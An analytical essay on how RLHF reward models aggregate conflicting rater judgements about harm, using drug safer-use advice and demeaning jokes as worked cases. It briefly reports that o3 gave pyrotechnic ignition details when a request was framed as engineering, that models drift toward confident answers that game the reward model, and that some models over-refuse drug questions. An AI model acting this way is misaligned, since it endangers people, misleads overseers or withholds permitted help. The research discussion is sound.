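# Minority Rater Preferences That Conflict with Safety Norms, and How Reward Models Should Treat Them

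## How reward models learn from raters who disagree about harm

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human judgement. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred one. These people, known as raters or annotators, often disagree, including about harm, such as whether a joke degrades somebody or whether advice endangers the person who asked for it. Sometimes a distinct group of raters consistently favours answers that are harmful according to other raters or the developer's written safety policy. The developer then has to decide how to treat that group's ratings. It could hold every group to one safety standard, discount some preferences before counting them, build a separate model of each group's preferences, prioritise the worst-served group, or let a jury decide. Each of these proposals changes the reward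 model, which predicts ratings.

### From comparisons to scores

The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer requests instead of merely continuing a text. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, usually built from a copy of the language model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they generate answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, alongside training on worked examples and on problems whose solutions a program can check. It matters most where no program can check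 the answer, and safety was one of its first popular uses.

A comparison is not yet a number. The bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a score r. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2.2 gives it 90%. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and no score by itself means "harmful". Developers who want an absolute limit can train a separate cost model that scores only harm.

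Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the answer the rater picked. It is small when the prediction was confident and right, and large when it was confident and wrong. If many raters judge the same pair of answers, A and B, and a share p of them pick A, the total loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A equals p. This happens when A's score minus B's is ln(p / (1 − p)).

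The formula suits a single rater whose opinion is fixed but whose answers vary at random. When applied to many raters, it still treats every departure from the common score as random error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes standard practice as assuming that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noisy readings of one shared truth. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that RLHF fits an "average" preference and so discards informative variation.

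### Training against the score

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that 51% of raters prefer. Even if the reward model has learned that narrow margin correctly, a language model trained only to maximise the average score will give the majority's answer every time. The reward model is also only a stand-in for what people want, and Lambert reports that optimising too heavily for its scores makes the language model drift towards long, confident answers that score well and help nobody.

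Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL: take the answers that the new model gives, and average the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL

where β is the KL weight. A heavy weight keeps the model close to where it began. The best solution to this problem has a known form, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). With only two answers in play this becomes

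new odds = starting odds × e^(gap / β)

Dividing the score gap by β distorts the result when raters are almost evenly split. When β is 0.1, training multiplies the gap by ten before applying it to the odds.

### Two disputes with the same numbers

In case A, raters who use drugs prefer frank advice on how to do so with less risk, while most other raters prefer a refusal. Written safety policies only partly support the majority. The policy in *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, forbids helping people to consume controlled substances but allows general information about the substances and their effects. Safer-use advice can fall under both rules. Models can be stricter than this policy. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), which tests how models treat particular kinds of user, includes an example in which a model refuses even to compare the effects of illegal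 drugs for a person with a drug addiction, because a comparison might encourage use.

In case B, a group of raters enjoys jokes that demean people outside the group and prefers them to inoffensive jokes. The other raters prefer the inoffensive jokes.

Now give both cases the same figures. The group makes up 20% of the raters and picks the contested answer, whether frank advice or demeaning joke, 90% of the time. The remaining 80% pick it 10% of the time. Everyone judges equally many pairs, and the developer trains one pooled reward model on all the judgements together. The contested answer wins

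0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

or 26% of comparisons. The gap between its score and its rival's is ln(0.26 / 0.74), about −1.05. What the language model then does depends on the KL weight and on how often it gave the contested answer to begin with.

| Share of contested answers before training | After, KL weight 1 | After, KL weight 0.5 | After, KL weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% | under 0.001% |
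| 50% | 26% | 11% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 76% | 53% | 0.03% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with a KL weight of 1 makes it reproduce the split in the raters' comparisons exactly. At a weight of 0.5, the contested answer appears 11% of the time, well under half its share of the comparisons. At 0.1, it appears about once in 35,000 answers, so the model almost never gives the answer that a fifth of the raters strongly and consistently preferred.

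The even start simplifies the arithmetic. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two real language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually gave one answer in each pair nearly all the probability, possibly because the answers differed in length. The KL penalty carries this imbalance into the trained model regardless of the raters' preferences. If the imbalance runs against a minority view, that view can disappear altogether, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They propose a different penalty that rewards variety in the answers, so that the trained model matches the split implied by the scores from any starting point. The model would then give frank advice 26% of the time in case A and a demeaning joke 26% of the time in case B, and it is hard to see why anyone should want the second result. More generally, Sorensen and colleagues point out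 that a model that mirrors a population's opinions in proportion will also mirror the harmful ones in proportion.

The calculation is the same in both cases. The reward model processes the text, so it can score jokes differently from drug advice, but raters pick the contested answer 26% of the time in both cases, so the comparisons train the model toward the same score gap of −1.05. The totals also don't show whether the disagreement comes from a distinct group of raters. If every rater picked the contested answer 26% of the time, the pooled reward model would learn the same gap.

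"Minority" here means a minority of the raters, whatever their standing in society. The 20% who enjoy demeaning jokes may belong to the dominant group in their country. A group that is large in the population can also be small among the raters if the developer recruited raters from somewhere else or if its customers are unrepresentative.

### What real rating data look like

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how often and why individual raters disagreed in two public datasets, MultiPref, which has four raters for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. After setting aside pairs on which the raters reported only ties or slight preferences, they found opposed preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes, and attributed a minority of the disagreements to rater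 error. Most arose because raters had different tastes in length, format or difficulty, or because the question was vague and the two answers reflected different readings of it. Only about one in twenty involved a choice between complying and refusing.

Conflicts over harm make up a small share of rater disagreement, so a developer who treats all disagreement alike will mostly be adjusting for people who like shorter answers. But how reward models handled the divided pairs is directly relevant to the two cases. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, using HelpSteer2 scores combined across raters. On pairs where the raters agreed, it separated the two answers by 1.57 points on average. On pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, it separated them by 1.34 points, and on pairs that most raters called a tie, by 0.86.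 The model thus treated strong disagreement almost like agreement, and training on every individual judgement did not fix this. This suggests that the gap of −1.05 in the worked example, where the reward model's scores accurately reflect the split, is rather optimistic compared with what happens in practice.

Many developers make the problem worse before training starts by collecting several judgements of each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. The contested answer in cases A and B wins the majority vote only 17% of the time with three randomly drawn raters, and 11% with five. It would never win if the whole rater pool voted on each pair.

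### Pooling as a voting rule

In real training, the reward model must rank many possible answers to the same question, not just two, and it pools raters' preferences by a rule that few of its users chose deliberately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters differ in ways the reward model has no access to, which they call hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of the underlying mathematics back to Zermelo. The 2023 paper added the application to RLHF.

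The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the eighteenth century. Usually, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. An equivalent version for pairwise comparisons defines an answer's Borda count as the average share of raters who prefer it to a rival, taken across all rivals. This rule favors broadly acceptable answers. An answer that most people find tolerable beside most alternatives can outrank one that a majority prefers to it in a direct contest, and answers that divide people sharply tend to rank low.

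Under this rule, adding drafts to the pool can change which of two answers ranks higher, even if no rater changes their mind about harm. Suppose the frank advice still wins 26% of its direct contests with the refusal, and add three badly written drafts of the advice to the pool. Everybody prefers the good version to the bad drafts, and the refusal beats each bad draft 74% of the time, for the same reasons as before. The refusal's Borda count is 74%. The good advice scores 26% against the refusal and 100% against each of the three drafts, an average of 81.5%. If the developer samples all the pairs evenly, a fully flexible reward model will score the frank advice above the refusal, and training will push the language model towards it, although raters chose the refusal in nearly three quarters of direct comparisons between the two. The same reversal happens with a demeaning joke and three feeble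 attempts at it.

Borda counting also rewards strategic voting. A rater who wants the refusal to win can help it by marking the botched drafts above the good advice, even while believing the good advice is better, because this lowers the good advice's score. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that RLHF inherits this weakness, so a group of raters who understand the system can steer it by misreporting their preferences.

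The rule also can't account for how much an answer matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot guides students through college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and are slightly annoyed to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poor students. If they make up 80% of customers, they outvote the 20% who would benefit greatly, and the chatbot stops mentioning the grant. The same can happen in Case A. If frank advice gives each member of the minority 10 units of benefit and every other rater 1 unit of discomfort, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 units, but the advice still loses the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a choice between two answers looks the same whether the rater cares a little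 or a great deal. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this loss by dividing the best average benefit a model could achieve with full knowledge of what users want by the average benefit it does achieve.

A reward model should not simply weight preferences by how strongly raters hold them. In case B, the group may enjoy its jokes intensely, and a reward model that added up intensities could favour the jokes for that reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves say that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

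In their experiment, training a reward model on conflicting judgments about harm produced a result that neither group of raters had asked for. They used comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, which had asked some raters to choose the more helpful answer and others to choose the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each set of comparisons and a third on both, then tested all three with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

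As a partial remedy, they trained reward models that return a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide spread indicates that raters would judge the answer very differently, and a cautious developer can then score each answer by the bottom end of its spread. In one version, this cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged. The method is a sensible guard against jailbreaks, but it would mark down the contested answers in both case A and case B, because they divide the raters equally and the method has no information about what the raters disagree over.

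In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) remark that the training objective acts as a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral. Designers can choose other rules, such as the max-min objective, which raises the score of whichever group the model serves worst. Any such rule that uses only the ratings has to treat A and B alike.

### Who bears the harm

The two cases differ in who bears the harm. In case A, the risk falls mainly on the people who want the answer, and they know about it and accept it. In case B, it falls on outsiders who did not ask for the joke and may never have had a chance to rate it. Many disputes fit neither case because the parties disagree about whether there is any harm. For example, members of an insulted group use a reclaimed slur among themselves as friendly speech, but a rater who sees the word on a list takes it as abuse.

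The datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied include ordinary requests. One user asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response was that there are none, and the other listed some. The risk in that case falls on the animal, not on the raters. Another user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the United States government. One model refused and the other cheerfully offered some. The disagreement in that case is over whether such a game hurts anyone.

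Real conflicts can also mix these features. Safer-use advice written for adults who have chosen to take a drug may reach a fourteen-year-old who has not, and a joke that a group tells at its own expense may spread to people who repeat it with contempt. A developer needs to know who would bear the harm and whether they agreed to it before judging how much moral weight each kind of conflict deserves. A form that only has raters pick the better of two answers does not collect this information.

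## The case for one safety standard for every group

A developer that can't tell from the ratings who would bear a harm can set a safety floor independently of them. The floor is a written rule about what no answer may do, and it applies to every group whatever that group prefers. The developer then uses ratings only to choose among the answers that comply. In case B, the raters who enjoy demeaning jokes could still influence which jokes the model tells, but they could not get it to demean people.

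The first argument for a floor is about consent. An adult can accept a risk to their own health, and a group can agree to rough humour among its own members, but however many of them agree, they can't consent on behalf of the people the jokes are about. Including those people among the raters doesn't solve this, because a pooled reward model averages their objections with everyone else's tastes. The argument is strong in case B but weak in case A, where the minority itself bears most of the risk.

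In both cases, one model usually serves everybody. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use AI systems directly at more than a billion a month. A developer that relaxes a rule for consenting adults also relaxes it for fourteen-year-olds, unless it can tell the two groups apart. How much personalised models would weaken this argument depends on which limits they keep.

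If a developer dropped a safety rule whenever enough raters disliked it, the rule would bind only people who had no wish to break it, and whether it survived would depend on which raters the developer recruited. If the two groups in case B swapped sizes, the demeaning joke would win 74% of comparisons instead of 26%, although it would do the same harm to the same people. A safety floor gives the same result in both situations, so it can protect a minority from a majority's tastes as well as a majority from a minority's.

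### What belongs in the floor

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that preferences would be the wrong target even if developers could measure them perfectly, because very large populations hold views that AI companies publicly reject. It cites a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. It also notes that well over two billion adults live in countries where the majority rejects homosexuality. A model that follows the local majority has to accommodate such views. A developer that won't allow this is already using a standard that doesn't come from the ratings, and Kazeev and Phan want it to say so openly.

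Proponents of a single standard set a minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the goal, so the model should solve the user's actual problem, and developers should judge it by results rather than approval. The other three restrict how the model may pursue that goal, and no gain in competence justifies an exception. For example, the model may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If no useful answer satisfies the restrictions, the model declines, since a refusal breaks none of them.

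They leave a lot of room for difference above the floor. A model should adapt its language, formality and dietary assumptions to the user. On trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation, it should present the range of reasonable views or fit its advice to the user's culture. They object to adaptation that breaches the floor, such as accepting bribery because it is locally normal or reproducing misogyny at the rate a population holds it. Their objection to reproducing misogyny would rule out the perfectly proportional model in case B, which tells a demeaning joke 26% of the time.

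An obvious objection is that this floor is itself a product of one culture, the post-Enlightenment West. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence they offer comes from some tradition, but reply that each item can be checked against something other than people's preferences. Accuracy can be checked against the facts, advice against its outcomes, honesty against the model's own internal probabilities, and the rule of law against whether officials apply rules predictably to everyone. None of these checks depends on which raters a developer recruits. Attitudes to gender roles have no comparable outside check, so a developer who wants to follow them can only count the people who hold them.

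This is a good reply about accuracy, but it doesn't address the dispute in case B. No benchmark settles whether a joke demeans somebody, and a demeaning joke need not be a lie or a crime. Under Kazeev and Phan's own test, a value counts as a legitimate trade-off if no outside benchmark favours one side and both sides respect the floor. Read literally, that test could allow the joke, though their comments on misogyny make it plain that they don't intend this. They mention limits on lawful but harmful content only in passing, as separate safety boundaries that stay in place.

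In case A, their floor arguably favours the minority. Safer-use advice can be accurate and honest. If it prevents overdoses, it is also competent by their standard, since they want developers to judge clinical recommendations by clinical outcomes. Their lawfulness rule mainly targets offences that shift costs onto others, such as fraud and bribery. A developer that adopts this floor therefore still has to write its own rule about harm.

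The floor is also more flexible than Kazeev and Phan's term for it, "non-negotiable", suggests. They accept that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch, so they settle for a standard of integrity higher than that of the surrounding society. Developers can tighten this standard as institutions allow. Their one hard limit is that the model must never assert what it represents as false.

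### A limit on average harm

The developer needs a training method that stops a very helpful answer from outweighing the rule about harm, whatever that rule contains. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential method that collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harm. Raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, animal abuse and drug abuse. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In case A, a rater could call the frank advice more helpful and the refusal safer without deciding which mattered more.

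The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harm judgements train a cost model. The cost model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with "more harmful" in place of "better". That formula alone would leave the zero point arbitrary, so Dai and colleagues fixed it with the safe and unsafe labels. They imagined an answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, gave it a cost of 0, and trained the cost model as if every unsafe answer had been judged more harmful than it and every safe answer less harmful. A positive cost then means harmful and a negative cost means safe.

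Training has to solve a constrained problem, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states in its simplest form:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

Here d is the most harm the developer will allow on average. The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. Training maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the amount of reward the model loses for each extra unit of cost. The developer doesn't fix λ in advance. Training alternates between improving the model at the current price and updating the price, which rises while average cost exceeds d and falls when there is room to spare. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe λ as a "shadow price for harmfulness".

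Suppose that in case A the frank advice has a cost of 2, the refusal has a cost of −1, and d is 0. The reward model, which now scores only helpfulness, scores the advice one point higher. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and the KL weight is 1, training without a cost limit would produce a model that gives the advice 73% of the time, for an average cost of about 1.2. With the limit, λ rises to about 0.56. Multiplied by the cost gap of 3, this lowers the advice's relative score by about 1.7 points, putting it 0.7 below the refusal. The model then gives the advice a third of the time, which makes the average cost exactly 0.

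So the model meets the limit while giving an answer with a clearly harmful score one time in three, because its refusals offset the harmful advice in the average. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every single answer, but switched to an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. In later rounds they compensated by requiring an average harmfulness score of −3 or lower. Averaging leaves a serious gap in a standard meant to protect every group, because a model could meet the limit across all its users while one group's questions kept drawing harmful answers, or while most of the harmful answers affected one set of outsiders. The developer would have to set a limit for each group or each answer to rule this out.

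The method met its own goals. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts, and three rounds of training reduced this to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. The researchers tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable weight on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

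But the raters who supplied the harm labels had already passed a test of agreement with the researchers. About 200 people applied, and 70 passed by matching at least 90% of the researchers' answer key. The researchers then checked a sample of every batch of labels, again requiring 90% agreement. Applicants with a consistently different view of harm would probably have failed, so the "human preferences" about harm in this dataset largely reproduce a standard the researchers had already chosen. Even so, the selected raters agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time.

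Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, addressed a different weakness. Training estimates average cost from a sample of answers, so a model can seem to meet the limit when it doesn't. Their method, HC-RLHF, adds a margin for this uncertainty during training and then tests the finished model on prompts not used in training. If a cautious upper estimate of average cost is still within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the earlier model. The developer chooses the acceptable chance of error, for example 10%.

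In 30 trials at that setting, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. In a separate comparison with five increasingly strict limits, it met all five and Safe RLHF met the three loosest, though the researchers tested each limit only once. The guarantee assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the test prompts, and it covers only the cost model's scores. If the cost model learned from raters to score safer-use advice as harmful, HC-RLHF can certify with high confidence a model that withholds that advice.

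### No reward for an unsafe answer

OpenAI used a method for GPT-5 in 2025 that scores each answer separately and takes its standard of harm from a written policy. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it as a replacement for training a model to either comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of the request. An earlier model, o3, had given detailed specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic device when the question read like an engineering exercise, and refused when a blunter version asked for the same information. The new training judges what the model writes:

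reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score measures compliance with the policy, so a severe or definite violation scores 0 and a mild one scores somewhere in between. An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, an answer that scores 0 on safety gets a total score of 0, however much users would like it.

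The table applies the formula to case A, using invented scores. Advice on taking a drug counts as help with consuming it under the strict policy and as health information under the lenient one.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety, strict policy | Reward, strict policy | Safety, lenient policy | Reward, lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank safer-use advice | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| General facts about the drug, with sources of help | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
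| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Training favours the general facts under the strict policy and the frank advice under the lenient one. The helpfulness scores are identical in both columns, so the raters who want the advice have the same influence in each. The outcome depends on who writes the safety policy and how the scoring model applies it. Even under the strict policy, these users get something better than a bare refusal, because the formula rewards indirect help.

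A developer that wants a rule to hold whatever raters prefer has to give every breach of it a safety score of zero, because strong demand for an answer can outweigh a mild violation. If the policy treated the frank advice as a mild violation and gave it a safety score of 0.6, its reward would be 0.54, just above the 0.5 for the general facts.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether people who had never seen the policy would accept the answers it produced. Three to five reviewers judged pairs of answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own idea of safety. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3's in 32%. A policy written inside a company can evidently produce answers that most outsiders find acceptable. But these figures combine all the reviewers' ratings, so a small group with a different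 standard would barely affect them. The prompts were also about wrongdoing, and people are more likely to agree about what is harmful there than in jokes.

### Why raters can't supply the floor

A developer might prefer to infer the safety standard from the ratings, on the theory that people who disagree about most things still share some basic rules. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that this can work. They split each person's score for an option into a personal part, which varies between people, and a shared part, which subtracts a penalty K from anything unsafe. Their result holds for single answers when K is more than twice the largest personal score in absolute value. If personal scores run from −3 to 3, switching from a safe answer to an unsafe one can raise the personal score by at most 6, so with a penalty above 6 everybody prefers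 every safe answer to every unsafe one. A reward model trained on unlimited pooled ratings will then rank all the safe answers above all the unsafe ones.

Their experiments with simulated robots fit the theorem. One group of simulated raters preferred a different running speed from the others and supplied ten times as much data, but all the raters penalised unsafe movement heavily. The pooled reward model learned to score safe runs above unsafe ones. It also overrated the dominant group's preferred speed. A further theorem explains this by showing that a group with a large enough share of the data determines the whole ranking. With only two options, any share above half is enough.

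The condition fails in case B because the group picks the demeaning joke 90% of the time. The joke's appeal to the group's members outweighs any penalty they attach to demeaning people. A pooled reward model will still rank the inoffensive joke higher, but only because the group that prefers it is larger.

Lin and Brown also consider people who measure harm the same way but tolerate different amounts. They define the consensus as the most permissive person's limit. If three groups have tolerances of 1, 1 and 5, the consensus is 5, because harm above 5 is the only harm all three reject. This reasonably describes what the groups agree on, but it makes a poor minimum safety standard when they disagree. An answer with a harm of 3 falls within the consensus limit even though two of the groups find it unacceptable. The group that enjoys demeaning jokes would set the limit on them, and recruiting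 an even more tolerant group would raise it.

Other ways of combining the three numbers have their own problems. Using the strictest tolerance gives every group a veto, so in case A raters who object to any mention of drugs could block the frank advice for everybody. The median follows the majority and changes with who is recruited. In the dispute over reclaimed slurs, the groups don't share a scale of harm. Ratings can confirm the rules that everybody already holds strongly, but someone has to decide the disputed ones and write them into a policy.

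### Values inside the safety rules

A safety floor contains the values of the people who write it. Laukkonen and colleagues, whose affiliations include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call this a "hidden value system". They observe that hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but that a model may well help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, although many people think factory farming is wrong. Calling the rules "safety" makes it easy to forget that someone judged one of these harmful and the other acceptable. Laukkonen and colleagues add that such rules tend to be static and to reflect a single culture, because they are written as if everyone agreed on what counts as harm.

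Published harm policies support this. Safe RLHF's 14 harm categories include sexually explicit material and "controversial topics, politics", alongside terrorism and child abuse. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing used to require a refusal whenever a request resembled one for advice or instructions. Yuan and colleagues report that the revised policy permits a broad overview of the methods car thieves use. The company had reconsidered how much help to give up for the sake of caution. In case A, a strict rule reflects a similar judgement, that discouraging drug use matters more than making it less dangerous. If that judgement is wrong, the minority who wanted the advice would bear the consequences. Whether platforms remove too much of what minorities say is a separate empirical question.

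Defenders of the floor can reply that people still agree most easily about harm. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that people can agree on what a model should not do without agreeing on what a good life is. Defenders can also point out that values are harder to see in ratings than in rules. Kazeev and Phan argue that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" really follows the preferences of whichever raters the company's budget happened to cover, and nobody outside the company can inspect or dispute that choice. They propose that developers publish each version of the floor with reasons, let affected communities challenge it, and check that the model complies with it across demographic and cultural groups.

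The argument from agreement is strongest for rules against things like bomb-making, which few raters dispute. For disputed rules, the case for a written minimum standard is that people can read and challenge it, but this helps only if a challenge can change the rule. A company that publishes its policy and ignores the replies shows people its values without giving them a say in those values.

The wording of a rule also determines how much of the dispute it settles. OpenAI's revised test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. In case A, the result depends on whether "harmful action" means taking the drug at all or only taking it dangerously. If the policy specifies which meaning applies, drug users and the people who treat them can challenge that decision. Otherwise, the meaning depends on how the scoring model rates each answer.

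## The case for discounting some preferences before counting them

A written floor restricts the model's answers but doesn't change the ratings. A developer can also intervene earlier by refusing to count certain ratings. The argument for doing so is that a wish to see other people demeaned gives the developer no reason to satisfy it, no matter how many raters in case B share it or how much they would enjoy having it granted.

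Philosophers developed the idea of discounting some preferences while arguing about utilitarianism, the theory that the right policy produces the most total satisfaction. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) starts from two examples that are difficult for the theory. Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence upsets a prejudiced majority. If the majority is large enough, removing the minority increases total satisfaction. Amartya Sen compared two societies, each with two people, that have the same levels of satisfaction. In the first, the government has moved wealth from the richer person to the poorer one. In the second, it lets one person torture the other for pleasure. Anyone who considers only the amounts of satisfaction has to call the two societies equally good.

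The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that real bigots never want anything intensely enough to outweigh the harm to their victims, and that ordinary moral intuitions aren't designed for fantasy cases. Chang answers that the prejudice can be quite mild, because at any given intensity, enough bigots per victim would make persecution satisfy more preferences overall.

The same reasoning counts against partial discounts in a reward model. Suppose the developer counts the joke-lovers' ratings in case B at half weight. The demeaning joke still wins if the group makes up more than two-thirds of the raters. At a tenth of the normal weight, the threshold is about 91%. For this reason, Chang would give such satisfaction no weight at all.

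Carrying this out takes one change to reward model training. The developer multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight w:

total loss = −Σ w × ln P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

An ordinary comparison gets a weight of 1 and an excluded one gets 0. Each weight applies to a comparison rather than a rater, so a rater whose preferences about demeaning jokes are excluded still has influence over everything else.

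The developer has to weight each comparison by the rater's reason for choosing an answer, not by which answer the rater chose. If the developer deleted every comparison that the demeaning joke won, the remaining raters would look unanimous. Training could then keep lowering the loss by widening the score gap, because no opposing comparisons would remain to limit it. Deleting those comparisons would in effect ban the joke, but less openly than a written rule would.

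### Malice and double counting

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought that only a person's own wants can determine what is good for that person. He nevertheless excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued, in a passage Chang quotes, that people's moral obligations to one another rest on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. Harsanyi still counted the spiteful person as a member of the moral community, but he excluded the spiteful part of their personality from consideration.

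Not every utilitarian would discount sadistic preferences. J. J. C. Smart thought that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that people recoil from sadists because sadists invariably do harm. If Smart is right, a utilitarian can count the sadist's pleasure, because the victim's pain is counted too. A developer can't rely on this argument, because a reward model reflects the victim's pain only if the victim is one of its raters.

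The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. The same vote can express either. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant favours a law school that excludes Black students. The applicant may want less competition for a place, or may despise Black people and want the races kept apart. Dworkin would not count the preference based on contempt, but he would still count the wish for easier admission, so his approach weakens the case for segregation without removing every preference in its favour.

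Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Utilitarianism attracts people because it weighs everybody's wishes equally, but once external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what they want depends partly on whether others respect them or approve of their way of life. H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring part of what someone cares about is undercounting. Hart is right about the arithmetic, since a rater in case A who picks the refusal out of disapproval has voted only once. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

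Dworkin's underlying argument is that a procedure built on equal weight can't stay neutral about a demand for unequal weight. A Nazi who wants Aryans' wishes to count for more than Jews' wishes is asserting a rival theory of how to count. Chang finds no strict contradiction here, since a utilitarian can think a theory is false and still count the satisfaction of people who believe it. But that utilitarian would be sacrificing some people's own interests to opinions the utilitarian thinks are wrong. This is also a good reason for developers to hesitate. A company that promises to treat its users equally would struggle to explain why one user gets worse answers because other users look down on them.

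Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, argues for trying this kind of sorting before resorting to rights. The usual response to perverse preferences is to override them with guarantees that protect people from sadists and meddlers, much as a safety floor does. Goodin calls that response premature and argues for trying to launder dirty preferences before discarding them. Chang quotes Goodin's name for the tool, "input filters", and his reason for using it, which is that choosing to decide things by adding up preferences already limits which preferences can sensibly be included. Goodin thinks people hesitate to launder preferences only because they know so little about what the preferences are made of. That hesitation is reasonable with ratings, because a click on one of two answers reveals almost nothing about the rater's motive.

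### What a liberal filter would exclude

Chang largely follows Dworkin in giving no weight to moral, political, altruistic and malicious preferences about how other people live, while still counting those about how the holder lives. Dworkin went further and discounted even an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others could have more, because the wish derives from a moral theory. Chang objects that a planner would then have a reason to discourage recycling, since the planner would count the recyclers' effort against it but ignore their satisfaction in it. Under Chang's version, a wish not to encounter pornography in public is a legitimate reason to restrict public displays, even if the wish is a moral one, but a wish that nobody else look at it in private carries no weight.

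This argument rests on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good.

In case A, the minority's preference easily passes the filter, because its members want information about a risk to their own bodies. The majority's preference is harder to classify. Some of these raters may want the model to refuse them personally, perhaps because they are trying to quit. But a rater who never takes drugs and picks the refusal is probably expressing a view about what drug users should be allowed to read, which is an external preference. The filter can therefore work against the safety norm. If the developer excluded three-quarters of the majority's ratings as external and the rest split as before, the two answers would tie. If it excluded all of them, the frank advice would win 90% of comparisons instead of 26%.

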